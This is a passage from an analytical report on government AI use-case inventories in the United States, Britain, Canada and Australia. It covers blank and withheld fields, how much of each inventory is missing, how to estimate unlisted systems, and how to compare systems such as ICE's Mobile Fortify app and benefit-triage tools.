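| Which details did DHS withhold? | No mark on any answer | Impossible to tell |

DHS answered "in-progress" when asked about an appeal process, so a person whom the app misidentified that month had no established way to appeal. DHS gave the same answer about testing before deployment, eight months after ICE started using the app.

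The code link probably doesn't apply, because OMB asks for it only if the code is open source. The missing privacy link is harder to interpret. EPIC wrote in November 2025 that ICE had not done a privacy impact assessment specifically for the app, although an earlier privacy document indicated that one was required. If that was still true in January, the correct answer was "no", perhaps with a link to any broader assessment that covered the app.

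ICE did not train, test or evaluate the matching models, and refers readers to CBP's entry for details. Another part of the same department may therefore know what ICE does not. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* presents this as part of a wider pattern, in which DHS describes low-risk office tools plainly but scatters information about high-impact systems across its components. Readers need both entries to understand one app, though a cross-reference is reasonable when CBP owns the models, since two separate accounts could contradict each other.

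An entry can give a definite answer without showing the basis for it. DHS answered "None" when asked which demographic variables the AI explicitly uses. ICE had never evaluated the models itself. It may have checked with CBP, but readers cannot tell how it knew.

### What public bodies may withhold

In the United States, OMB lets agencies withhold information if publishing it would conflict with the law or government-wide policy, and gives the exemptions in freedom-of-information law as an example. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must remove those and publish the rest. It may not withhold a use case merely because the public never interacts with the system. It also may not withhold information to prevent embarrassment or to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error.

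If a federal agency ran the fictional fraud model, it could probably remove the list of warning signs the model looks for, but it would still have to publish the model's purpose and supplier. It could not delete the admission that nobody had tested the model just because journalists might report that.

The form has a question about withholding a whole use case but none about withholding a single answer, and OMB does not tell agencies to give readers a reason. A detail that an agency lawfully removed can therefore look the same as a question that nobody answered. Someone also has to check that agencies follow the rules. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that an earlier inspector general's audit found DHS had left 66 use cases out of its public inventory without formal justification.

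The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets out the British rules, and current guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, still refers departments to it. Officials imagine that they have written a full internal entry and that someone has requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. If they would release all of it, they publish it in full. If they would black out some parts, they remove those parts or make them less specific. In the rare cases where they could not even confirm that the tool exists, they publish no entry.

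Some of the act's exemptions do not apply to inventory entries. Entries describe tools, not individuals, so officials should not need the exemption for personal data. The cost limit does not apply either, because each tool needs only one entry, whereas the public can make any number of requests.

The policy recommends filling a wholly exempt field with "EXEMPT" followed by a reason, and gives two examples. In one, the reason is only "National security". In the other, officials explain that details of the datasets could help malicious actors evade the tool and endanger the country's defence, and they cite the relevant section of the act. The longer reason is much better because a reader can ask whether that harm is plausible for that dataset.

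In most cases, the policy favors a broader description over an explicit redaction. A department might write "financial records" where the full answer would name three databases. This gives readers more information than "EXEMPT" would, but they cannot tell whether the department was protecting something or just wrote a vague answer. Adding "some detail withheld" and a reason would solve this.

### Gaming, security and trade secrets

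People can game a system if they know how it works, but this justifies withholding only some fields. If the fictional benefits department announced that its model treated newly opened bank accounts as suspicious, fraudsters would use old ones. The UK government advises departments to be careful with technical design and data, but says they may still be able to explain how the tool fits into the wider decision. A fraudster gains almost nothing from learning that a caseworker reads every flagged file. Publishing how many honest claimants the model flags could be very embarrassing for the department, but it would not help fraudsters avoid being flagged.

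Publishing technical details could also help hackers. The British guidance suggests simple precautions, such as giving a team's email address so that attackers have no named official to target. It also argues that "obscurity is a weak cyber security defence", because if the form's general answers would endanger a tool, the tool probably has weaknesses that need fixing anyway. This is broadly right, but fixing a weakness takes time, and a department can reasonably withhold a detail until the weakness is fixed. The entry could give a date for reviewing the decision to withhold it.

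Suppliers may object that an entry would reveal their trade secrets. According to the British policy, using the commercial exemption too broadly would undermine the whole standard, and companies selling tools for decisions about the public should be comfortable with this level of openness. Departments should make this expectation clear when they invite bids. Most of the information required on the form is the kind a company might already publish in a white paper.

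This reply works better for new contracts than for old ones, where a department may have little leverage. If a supplier refuses to tell the department what data it used, the department is not withholding anything and should write "not known to the department; the supplier has declined to say". That entry would also warn other departments thinking of buying the product.

### How much is missing

Several studies have measured the gaps, but they count different things.

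| Study | Inventory | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings | United States, 2025 | More than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lack some required information about safeguards |
| Brookings | United States, 2025 | Most use cases have no details of how anyone developed the system |
| Das and colleagues | Canada, 2025 | 24.4% of entries do not specify data practices |
| GAO | United States, 2022 | 15 of the 20 agencies with use cases had incomplete or inaccurate data |

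The 85% figure is the share of entries that lack an answer to at least one of OMB's nine questions about risk management, so the share of answers missing may be much lower. If agencies answered each question 81% of the time and the gaps fell at random, about 85% of entries would be incomplete (0.81⁹ ≈ 0.15, the share that would be complete). Real gaps probably cluster in certain agencies, so some entries may be nearly complete and others almost empty. An agency may also have a safeguard in place that its entry doesn't report.

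The fields an agency must complete depend on the system's stage and risk, so some of the missing information about development may not have been required. But FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies also left the topic area blank for a significant portion of uses, even though they presumably know what their own systems are for.

An older inventory can help readers interpret a blank in a newer one, because it may show that the agency once had an answer. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs had explained its risk management in more detail in 2024 than in 2025. She accepts that the department may be publishing less while taking the same care, but says the change made her much less confident that it is.

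In Canada, 24.4% of 409 entries is about 100 systems. Das and colleagues also report that 21.4% of the systems use personal information. If none of those systems is among the 100, the true share could be between 21.4% and 45.8%, depending on what departments would have answered for the 100. The study cannot narrow that range. Das and colleagues replaced empty categories with "Unspecified", which makes counting easier but groups departments that forgot a question with those that had a reason not to answer.

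Completed fields in the Canadian register can be nearly as unhelpful as blank ones. Many descriptions give only "internal documents" or "data from SharePoint", Microsoft's software for storing and sharing files. Das and colleagues also found little detail about the data and users of a cybersecurity product and a system that detects prohibited items in air passenger screening. They suggest some of the vagueness may be intentional, for security. That would be a fair reason to withhold details, but the departments should label them as withheld.

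### Complete but uninformative

According to EconoTimes, GAO found in February 2026 that DHS's January inventory contained the required information. That seems to conflict with the Brookings figure, published two months later.

EconoTimes does not name the document behind GAO's finding. It may be a follow-up to GAO's 2023 review, which recommended that DHS add all the required information to its inventory. DHS submitted a newer version in March 2024, and GAO decided that gaps remained. If the February finding closed that recommendation, GAO was checking only whether DHS had supplied the required information, not whether its systems are safe or accurate.

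GAO and Brookings could both be right on the numbers alone. DHS has 55 of the government's 445 high-impact uses, or about 12%, and Brookings' figure allows just under 15% of deployed ones to be complete. But if both are right and deployed uses are divided among agencies in roughly the same proportions, fewer than 12 of the other 390 could be complete, which would put DHS surprisingly far ahead of the other agencies.

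More likely, the two used different tests. "In-progress" is one of the form's multiple-choice answers, so DHS could answer every question about Mobile Fortify without having finished any safeguards. An auditor checking for required answers would find them all, but a researcher looking for information about the safeguards in place would find almost none and could fairly count the entry as incomplete.

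Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, a Just Security analysis, that readers of the inventory cannot judge how risky a system is or what it does to the people it affects. GAO's finding does not contradict this. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford also accuse DHS and ICE of failing to meet even the current administration's minimal transparency standards. That is harder to reconcile with a clean result from GAO, but the standards involve more than filling in the inventory's fields in January, and FedScoop reported that DHS published its update on safeguards months after the April deadline.

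By 12 June, DHS had changed its answer about monitoring Mobile Fortify to "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", according to EconoTimes. The field was complete before and after the change. The new answer is better news, if accurate, but DHS gives no results from the monitoring. A more useful answer would state what ICE checks and what it found, for example that supervisors reviewed 500 matches in May and that 12 were wrong. (Those figures are invented.)

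A complete answer can also be wrong. In January, ICE listed a high-impact translation tool as not yet deployed, but in the update that FedScoop examined, ICE gave the tool's start date as June 2025. If that date is right, the tool had already been used in immigration interviews for months when the public inventory listed it as undeployed.

An inventory's measured completeness can improve when an agency publishes less. ICE moved its licence plate reader from deployment back to a pilot, without giving a reason, and deleted its answers about safeguards, all of which had been "in-progress". Those questions are not compulsory for a pilot, so the empty fields no longer count as gaps. The move removed an incomplete entry from the group that Brookings measured, which makes the completeness percentage for the rest look slightly better.

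### How to write down an unknown

Researchers should record an unknown in enough detail for someone else to repeat the search. That means stating what they looked for, where, on what date, and who could answer. For Mobile Fortify, a record might look like this:

| Part | Record |
|---|---|
| Sought | How often the app returns the wrong person |
| Searched | ICE's entry in an online copy of DHS's January 2026 inventory |
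| Date of search | 5 December 2026 |
| Result | No figure found; ICE refers readers to CBP for details of the models |
| Who could answer | CBP, which operates the models, or its supplier, NEC |

CBP may know the error rate, so "the error rate is unknown" would claim too much. Failing to find an error rate in a search does not show that ICE has never measured one, though that might be true. The version matters as well as the date. The statement "ICE has not finished its monitoring protocols" would have been out of date by June if it did not mention the January version.

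The list of places searched matters because inventories are only one source. According to a privacy document on the app, summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, people cannot decline to be photographed, and the government keeps the pictures for 15 years, even if they match nobody. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) took the size of the face databases from other federal records. OMB's form has no questions about these facts, so a researcher who searched only the inventory would have reported them as not found.

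Public bodies could make much of this work unnecessary by adding a short menu to each field with the choices "no", "not applicable", "withheld" and "not known". Choosing one would take an official a few seconds. Busy officials might choose "not applicable" whenever a question was awkward, so the form should require a sentence of explanation for every choice except "no". It should also name an office that can answer questions about the missing information.

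## Systems missing from the inventory, and what totals show

An inventory may leave out a system entirely, and a menu for blank fields doesn't fix that. *Coverage* is the share of systems in use, within an inventory's stated scope, that have an entry. If a government uses 80 systems that belong in its inventory and 60 of them have entries, coverage is 75%. Planned and retired systems don't count towards either number, even if the inventory lists them.

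Anyone can count the 60, but the 80 is much harder to establish, and the government itself may not know it. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked how many AI tools were in live use across British central government. The minister, Murray (2026), gave no number in his answer, *Government Departments*, and wrote that there was "no single mandated reporting mechanism that centrally tallies every operational tool". Outsiders therefore have to find systems some other way and check whether each one has an entry.

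### Other places to look

Freedom-of-information requests cost little to file, but they retrieve only what somebody has written down. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports on a request to Britain's Ministry of Defence, which keeps no central record of AI use in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces. American requests are also subject to the same exemptions as the federal inventory, so a secret system may be missing from both the inventory and the replies to requests.

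A lawsuit can force an agency to release records it first refused to give. But lawsuits are slow and expensive, and each covers only the agencies someone chose to sue.

Procurement records miss the systems that officials build themselves. Brookings found that agencies had built 28% of fully deployed federal uses purely in-house, counting only uses whose entries give this information. Contracts are also hard to match to systems. The 13 purchases GAO examined involved 44 contracts and agreements, so a researcher who counted contracts would have overestimated the number of systems.

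A contract may not mention AI at all. The FBI told the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General that suppliers may embed AI in their products, and that it doesn't usually get the technical details a buyer needs to verify this. An agency cannot list AI it doesn't know it has, so this problem affects official inventories and surveys as well.

Surveys can identify in-house systems if officials reply and understand the question. An audit's findings depend on which records the auditors start with. GAO began its review of 23 agencies with the use cases they had reported, which is a good way to find mistakes in entries but not to find missing ones. The inspector general who found that DHS had left out 66 use cases without justification presumably had a list that was not public.

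### Immigration enforcement and the FBI

Three advocacy groups obtained DHS records through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) reports that, according to those records, ICE had roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. If all 42 belonged in the inventory and the 23 were among them, the inventory covered about 55% of ICE's tools.

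Both conditions are uncertain. The records list tools and the inventory lists use cases, so two tools that serve one purpose might share an entry. ICE may have adopted some of the tools after DHS last updated its inventory. At the time, agencies could also leave out sensitive law enforcement uses, an exception that the federal advisory committee NAIAC wanted to narrow (*Expand the AI Use Case Inventory*, 2024). Tools under this exception were hidden from the public, but they were outside the inventory's scope, so omitting them would not reduce its coverage.

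Mackler's figures for ICE don't support her description of agencies disclosing "only a small fraction" of their AI tools, since 23 is more than half of 42. For CBP, the records list about 75 systems, 62 of them active, and the agency's public page now lists roughly 60 active use cases. Mackler says the figures have converged. CBP may now list nearly everything, or it may have stopped using some of the 2024 systems and added newer ones while others stayed off the list. Someone would have to match the names to find out.

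The gap at the FBI looks larger. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that Katie Noyes, the bureau's chief AI officer, told a conference that the FBI had 139 approved use cases. The inventory the Justice Department published in January listed 50. An FBI spokesperson said that additional approvals would appear in the next annual inventory.

Timing could explain the whole difference, but only if the FBI had started adding AI uses much faster. Its inventory grew by 31 entries, from 19 in 2024 to 50 in 2025, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. Reaching 139 in less than a year would take 89 more. That is possible, given how quickly AI has improved. Some of the 139 may also be common office uses that do not need individual entries, and the Justice Department acknowledges that it withheld some information from its inventory.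 The FBI could resolve most of the uncertainty by publishing how many of the 139 it had already approved when it compiled the January list.

The FBI's rising count also partly reflects increased disclosure. According to NAIAC, the Justice Department's inventory for 2022 was one page long and listed a single FBI use, a system for analysing crime tips. The FBI probably had more than one use of AI that year.

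### The independent British register

In February 2023 the Public Law Project (2023) launched the Tracking Automated Government register, which listed 41 tools that British public bodies used to make or inform decisions. The charity's legal director said that only six tools in current use had been explained under the government's standard. By October the register listed 55 tools.

The charity's list was good evidence that many tools used in policing, benefits and immigration had no official entry. It was also a minimum, because the charity could list only the tools it knew about. But it would be wrong to conclude that the official inventory covered 15% of systems (6 of 41), because publication was voluntary then and the charity included police forces and local councils, which are still outside the mandatory scope. The official inventory has since grown to more than 120 entries.

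According to Murray, a department team that requests money for a tool within the standard's scope must now commit to publishing an entry before it receives the funds. This should improve coverage of new purchases, but it is less likely to cover AI features added to software the department already pays for. Someone also still has to check that the team publishes the entry.

That February, Murray also answered a question about whether his department kept, or planned to keep, a register of AI systems across government. He pointed to the existing repository on the government's website, which departments are still filling as the mandatory rollout continues, and did not announce a broader one. Because of the standard's scope, even a complete repository would not give the number of AI tools in live use.

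### Surveys and statements in Australia

New South Wales had no public inventory, but its ombudsman's survey gives an estimate of what one should contain. *Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (Weatherall, Henman and colleagues, 2024) reports that 77 of the 206 state departments and agencies contacted replied. They reported 136 systems, about a third of which were planned, in development or on trial. Of 128 local councils, 35 replied, and 14 of those reported 77 systems.

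The low response rate matters most for the councils because the number of systems they reported varies so much. Six of the 25 metropolitan councils replied and reported 46 systems, or nearly eight each. Thirteen councils in the two rural categories replied, and none named a system. If the councils that did not reply use as many systems on average as those of the same type that did, all 128 have about 280, more than three times the reported number. But about two-thirds of that estimate is extrapolated from six metropolitan councils. Councils with many systems may also have been more likely to reply, which would make the estimate too high, or less likely because of the work involved, which would make it too low.

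The state figure was certainly incomplete. After the ombudsman followed up with agencies, Bello y Villarino and colleagues had 163 state systems to study. Weatherall and colleagues call their work "a mapping, not a counting", partly because they let officials decide what counted as one system. One agency might report a large database as a single system, while another might report five functions that run on a similar database as five systems.

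Australian federal policy instead requires most departments and agencies to publish an AI transparency statement, a web page that explains in general terms how the organisation uses AI. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, looked for these statements six months after the February 2025 deadline and eventually assembled 110. The Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, gave them a list of 92 bodies it considered bound by the policy and fully compliant.

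The researchers identified another 30 bodies that might be bound to publish a statement but for which they found none, including the Reserve Bank and the National Disability Insurance Agency. If all 30 are bound, about 75% of the bodies that should publish a statement do so (92 of 122), not 100%. Some of them may be exempt, so the true figure is probably in between. A 100% compliance rate means little if bodies are listed as bound only when they have published a statement. The official list also includes a health agency that closed in 2014 and omits 23 bodies that do have statements, most of which the researchers thought should be bound.

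Some of the 30 may have a statement that the researchers missed. They first overlooked the Bureau of Meteorology's statement, probably because the bureau was moving to a new website. These figures also count organisations, not systems. A department publishes one statement whether it has one AI system or a hundred, so even full compliance would not reveal how many systems the government uses.

### Estimating what nobody has listed

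Comparing two lists reveals the systems that one of them missed. A method called *capture–recapture* can also give a rough estimate of how many are missing from both. Ecologists use it to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, they probably marked about half of the fish.

The official inventory can serve as the first catch and an independent list as the second. Let *n*₁ be the number of systems in the inventory, *n*₂ the number on the independent list, *m* the number on both, and *N* the unknown total. If the independent list is a fair sample, the share of it that also appears in the inventory should be close to the inventory's coverage of all systems:

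*m* / *n*₂ ≈ *n*₁ / *N*, so *N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose an inventory lists 60 systems, researchers list 40, and 26 are on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 40 / 26, or about 92. Together the lists contain 74 different systems, so about 18 would be missing from both, and the inventory's coverage would be about 65%.

The weak point is the fair sample. A controversial police tool is likely to be on both lists, because journalists ask about it and officials know that they will be asked. An obscure tool for sorting licence applications may be on neither. Suppose the government really has 150 systems, divided like this:

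| | All systems | In the inventory | On the researchers' list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 50 | 40 | 30 | 24 |
| Obscure | 100 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 150 | 60 | 40 | 26 |

The totals are the same as before, so the estimate is still 92, although the true number is 150. The researchers' list overlaps heavily with the inventory because both consist mostly of well-known systems. The overlap makes the inventory, which covers 40% of the systems, look more complete than it is.

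Applying the formula to each group separately corrects the error in this example. It gives 40 × 30 / 24 = 50 well-known systems and 20 × 10 / 2 = 100 obscure ones. In practice the second figure would be very unreliable, because it depends on only two systems that appear on both lists. With one more match the estimate would fall to 67, and with one fewer it would rise to 200. The researchers would also need a way to decide which systems were obscure without relying on the two lists.

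Other problems make the estimate too high. Campaigners may look for systems the government has not listed, which reduces the overlap. Including systems outside the inventory's scope, such as a council's tools when only central departments have to publish, also reduces it. Researchers can also fail to notice that two names refer to the same system. Brookings notes that some federal agencies do not give their use cases unique identifiers, which makes matching harder even between two editions of the same inventory.

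The published comparisons for ICE, the FBI and Britain give the sizes of two lists but not the number of systems on both, so anyone applying the formula would first have to match the entries. For sensitive areas, the result would probably be best read as a minimum, because a system that is exempt from disclosure is unlikely to appear on any list.

### Where the federal totals come from

Government Executive reports that American federal use of AI grew by 105% in 2025, while Brookings reports 69%. Both figures use the same total of 3,611 use cases but compare it with different versions of the 2024 inventory.

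| Version | Agencies | Use cases | Labelled as affecting rights or safety, or high-impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 inventory, 17 December 2024 | 37 | 1,757 | 227 |
| 2024 inventory, 23 January 2025 | 41 | 2,133 | 351 |
| 2025 inventory, April 2026 | 41 or 56 | 3,611 | 445 |

The first row is from OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), a summary written one day after agencies' lists were due. OMB's updated summary, *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), adds the four agencies that were still missing: the Department of Justice with 240 use cases, Transportation with 66, Education with 54 and the National Credit Union Administration with 16. Those add up to 376, the difference between the two totals.

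The 69% figure is therefore better, because the 105% figure compares a 2025 list that includes the Justice Department with a 2024 list that does not. The choice of 2024 version matters even more for the riskier systems, because all 124 added in January belonged to the Justice Department. The number of labelled uses almost doubled from the December version and rose by 27% from the January version, though the definition changed in the meantime. Some reports mix the two versions. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) gives the correct earlier total of 2,133 but calls 3,611 "more than double", which would require more than 4,266.

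Government Executive counts 56 agencies that submitted inventories for 2025, while Brookings counts 41 that documented use cases. Brookings divides its 41 into 13 large agencies with an average of 211 use cases, 17 midsize ones with an average of 48, and 11 small ones with 60 altogether. These add up to about 3,620, which matches the full total of 3,611 after allowing for rounding, so the other 15 agencies must have contributed almost no use cases.

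These agencies may have submitted returns that listed no individual use cases. USITC, for example, published only a table of common office uses, and OMB also requires agencies that use no AI to notify it. Either kind of agency could be counted as having submitted without adding to the 3,611. This explanation fits the numbers, but neither Government Executive nor Brookings confirms it.

The agency count was 41 in both 2024 and 2025, but Brookings reports that nine agencies listed use cases for the first time in 2025. At least nine of the 2024 agencies must therefore be missing from the 2025 count.

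### Growth in use and growth in reporting

NASA reported 18 use cases in 2024 and 425 in 2025. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's strategy and actual use had not changed much. NASA had started including research and development projects it had previously left out, after changes to the reporting requirements and feedback on its 2024 submission. That decision accounts for 407 of the 1,478 use cases added across the government, or more than a quarter.

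Without NASA, the total rose 51%, from 2,115 to 3,186. Some of that increase probably reflects changes in reporting. The Department of Energy's inventory grew from 79 use cases to 340, and the department had attributed an earlier jump, in 2023, to a clarification of what counted as research. Without Energy as well, the increase is 40%, though the department may have adopted much more AI in 2025. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, said the overall increase probably came from both better reporting and new uses, and also from NASA.

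Comparing the same agencies from year to year removes one source of error, which is that new agencies start reporting. The federal total roughly tripled from 2023 to 2024, based on Brookings' figures, but the number of agencies reporting use cases also rose from 21 to 41. In the 11 agencies selected for GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), the total rose 94%, from 571 to 1,110. These agencies are not a random sample, and they could still have changed what they reported, as NASA did a year later.

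The total of 3,611 also includes many AI uses that are not in full operation. About 9% are retired uses, which OMB requires agencies to list one last time in the following year's inventory. According to Brookings, nearly 60% of the uses with a known status are pilots or not yet deployed. That leaves roughly 1,100 to 1,300 in full operation, depending on whether the 60% includes retired uses. But the total omits defence and intelligence uses, common office tools that agencies report collectively, and any AI that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, deployed in other agencies.

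The total also doesn't reflect how much people use each system. An OMB official said in April that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, FedScoop reports. Such a chatbot may have a single entry, or only a line in the separate list of commercial products, while a prototype that three scientists are testing can have its own entry. If a benefits agency retired two minor tools and began running one new model on every claim, its total would rise by one in the first year, because the retired tools would still count. A year later the total would be one below its original level, even though the model still checked every claim.

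## Comparing systems across institutions and over time

Readers who want to know how a government treats people have to compare individual systems, because they can learn little from totals. They might ask whether two countries' benefit offices let software close a case, or whether one office has started to allow this since last year. Either comparison starts with a *profile* of each system, a set of answers that readers can compare one by one with another system's, without adding them up.

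### A method in seven steps

1. Choose systems that do a similar job. A model that picks claims for a fraud check belongs with other tools that do so, even if some of them use fixed rules.
2. Fix the questions before reading the entries. Otherwise it is tempting to ask only what the fullest entry happens to answer.
3. Build a *crosswalk*, a table showing which fields of different inventories ask the same question and which have no counterpart.
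4. Record a source and a date for each answer, and save a copy of the page.
5. Have two people answer every question independently, using the same documents.
6. Settle disagreements by going back to the documents, and report how often the two people agreed at first.
7. Send each public body its profile and invite corrections.

Researchers also need a rule for weak evidence. *AI in Public Sector Transparency Tool*, a template by Nayyar, Sengupta and Venturini for documenting government systems, tells users to record an audit only if a document shows that someone audited the system itself, so a yearly audit of the whole ministry doesn't count. The template also separates the purpose a public body states from the purpose independent sources report. A profile of ELITE, ICE's address-finding tool, would give both DHS's and 404 Media's accounts of its purpose and cite each.

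Two people can agree on many answers by luck. *Cohen's kappa* is a common correction for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which they agreed and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the risk ratings in the New South Wales study (53% agreement, against about a third expected by chance), kappa is about 0.3, which is low. The two researchers had only short descriptions, so fuller documents would probably help more than extra training.

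In Das and colleagues' study of the Canadian AI Register, one author coded the entries first, and the other three then discussed and refined the codes. This is a normal way to develop categories, but the other three had seen the first author's codes, so their judgments were not independent.

Public bodies should be able to correct facts but not change the questions. If a department writes back that officers check every case, the researchers can ask for the written procedure, then publish the original answer and the correction, both with their dates.

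### A crosswalk for three inventories

This crosswalk covers the United States federal inventory, the British standard and Canada's AI Register.

| Question | United States | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the system for? | Problem to solve and expected benefits | Description and rationale | Description |
| What does it produce? | Outputs | Part of the free-text description | Partly: "capabilities" and "results" |
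| What part does the output play in the decision? | Partly: high-impact label | How the tool fits into the wider process | No counterpart |
| Who built it? | Bought or built; vendor | Supplier and its role | Developer; vendor |
| Who is responsible for it? | Agency | Senior responsible owner | Department |
| Who set its objectives? | No counterpart | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Who approves each action? | No counterpart | Partly: human review | No counterpart |
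| How can people appeal? | Multiple choice; compulsory only for deployed high-impact uses | Free text | No counterpart |
| What limits the harm if it fails? | Multiple choice; compulsory only for deployed high-impact uses | Partly: risks | No counterpart |
| What has the public body withheld? | Whole use cases only | "EXEMPT" and a reason, for wholly exempt fields | No counterpart |

"No counterpart" differs from the six kinds of missing answer described earlier because nobody asked the department the question. A profile should record it as "not asked". Otherwise Canada's departments would seem to be hiding their appeal routes, even though the form has no space for them.

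Canada's gaps partly reflect how officials chose the fields. According to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, they based the first version on a review of good practice elsewhere and on the data they already had. This made it quick to publish, but departments may never have had a central record of who can override a system.

Similar terms can also produce false matches when researchers compare systems across countries. The American "high-impact" label is a legal judgement about whether a system's output is a principal basis for a serious decision, while the Canadian "impact level" is based on a points total from a questionnaire that departments complete under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making.

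The same Canadian questionnaire covers the system's role, overrides and appeals, so it can fill several gaps in the crosswalk. But it helps only with systems subject to the directive, and researchers have to find it separately.

### Three tools that sort a queue

The Canadian example is the unemployment insurance tool from Employment and Social Development Canada (ESDC). When new information about a claim arrives, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit. Officers have had about 300,000 recalculations to do each year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic, according to the department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the tool. The tool is a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. It predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged.

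*Urgent Journal Messages*, an entry from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), describes the British tool. People who receive Universal Credit, a benefit for those on low incomes or out of work, can write to staff through an online journal. The tool flags messages that may indicate a risk of harm. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) gives the volume as two million messages a month.

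The American example is AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing, from the DHS inventory. It handles tips for immigration enforcement, so the comparison is about how software sorts incoming work, not how American agencies treat benefit claims.

| | Canada: insurance claims | Britain: journal messages | United States: ICE tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Random forest | Machine learning on the words in a message | Generative AI |
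| Task | Predicts the result of a recalculation | Predicts a risk of harm | Summarises and sorts tips |
| What happens next | The programme can close cases with no predicted change; officers focus on the rest | Staff can respond to urgent messages sooner | A person decides what to do with a tip |
| Who is responsible | The department has assigned responsibility but does not name the post | A service owner in Working Age Services; no outside supplier | ICE |
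| How people can intervene | Officers can override the tool; claimants can challenge a decision | Staff can judge each message they read | Not high-impact, so the appeals question is not compulsory |
| A likely serious error | An underpaid claimant never gets the money | An urgent message waits | An important tip waits, or a summary misleads an official |

Two of these tools affect only the order in which people handle or read things. The Canadian tool can also lead to a case being closed. ESDC and DWP both describe their tools as helping staff to prioritise, so a researcher who searched inventories for that word would group them together.

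The tool's description in Canada's AI Register does not make clear whether officers ever see the cases in which the tool predicts no change. The impact assessment suggests that they never see most of these cases. The department writes that the tool will allow it to close such cases, and that officers review a random sample of them.

An officer will also do the recalculation if the claimant asks about the file. That safeguard depends on claimants knowing that a recalculation was due, but the directive does not require the department to give notice at this tool's impact level. The department also reports that the tool cannot produce reasons for its predictions. Someone owed money could therefore have a right to challenge the outcome but never learn that they had grounds to do so.

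Accuracy is harder to compare. According to ESDC, the tool "accurately identifies claims with no change" 90% of the time. The project's earlier *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* put the probability of a change at around 10%. If that rate applies to all the claims, about 900 of every 1,000 recalculations would change nothing, and the department could close all 1,000 without a model and be right about 90% of the time.

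The department may mean that the model finds 810 of the 900 unchanged claims. The share of closed cases that are mistakes would then depend on how many of the other 100 claims the model also marks as unchanged. That share would be about 1% if it wrongly marks 10 (10 of 820) and 10% if it wrongly marks 90 (90 of 900). Both are consistent with the department's wording. The department might instead mean that 10% of the cases marked "no change" would have changed. Anyone comparing this tool with another would need to ask ESDC which figure it calculated.

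The three documents also differ in depth. The Canadian department answered dozens of questions about safeguards, while the American form made the main safeguard questions optional for a tool with this label. Canada's tool therefore has the longest list of safeguards in the table, but that doesn't show it is the safest. ICE may also let officials reorder tips whenever they like, but the form didn't require it to report this.

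The table also shows how the choice of systems shapes the result. DWP also uses a model to look for false claims for Universal Credit advances. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that DWP launched the model in 2021 and was still using it in April 2026. If the British column had covered that model, the comparison would have been about suspected fraud and stopped payments, and the Canadian tool might have looked mild.

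Even a good assessment needs checking. ESDC answered "yes" when asked whether the tool connects to other IT systems, and "yes" when asked whether its information stays in a closed system with no such connections. The department may have read the second question more narrowly. Researchers could settle this by emailing the department, which is a good reason to show public bodies their profiles before publication.

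### What existing comparisons compare

Some published comparisons are about systems and others are about inventories, and the two are easy to confuse. A country's systems can be harmful even if its inventory form is excellent, and the reverse is also possible.

In the November 2024 edition of their review, Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena compare 83 inventories, 75 of which were active. They checked each one against a list of facts that a government could publish about a system. Sixty-nine inventories give the system's name, 68 describe what it does and 52 name the unit responsible. They found none that records whether officials cancel decisions made with a system. The comparison is useful to a government designing an inventory form, but it cannot show whether a particular system is any good.

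Overlaps between inventories can also distort a count of systems. Amsterdam's own inventory had four entries, and the Dutch national inventory had 41 for the city. Adding the two lists gives 45, but two entries appeared in both, so there were only 43 different entries.

The template by Nayyar and colleagues is for comparing systems and has one row for each. A group of campaigners and academics in a UNESCO network developed it between September 2025 and April 2026, after reviewing 27 existing initiatives. The digital-rights organisation Derechos Digitales hosts it. The template has 50 questions, of which 32 are "core" because outsiders in many countries will struggle to answer the rest. One of the 50 asks for the name and title of the official who authorised deployment, which none of the three inventories in the crosswalk requires.

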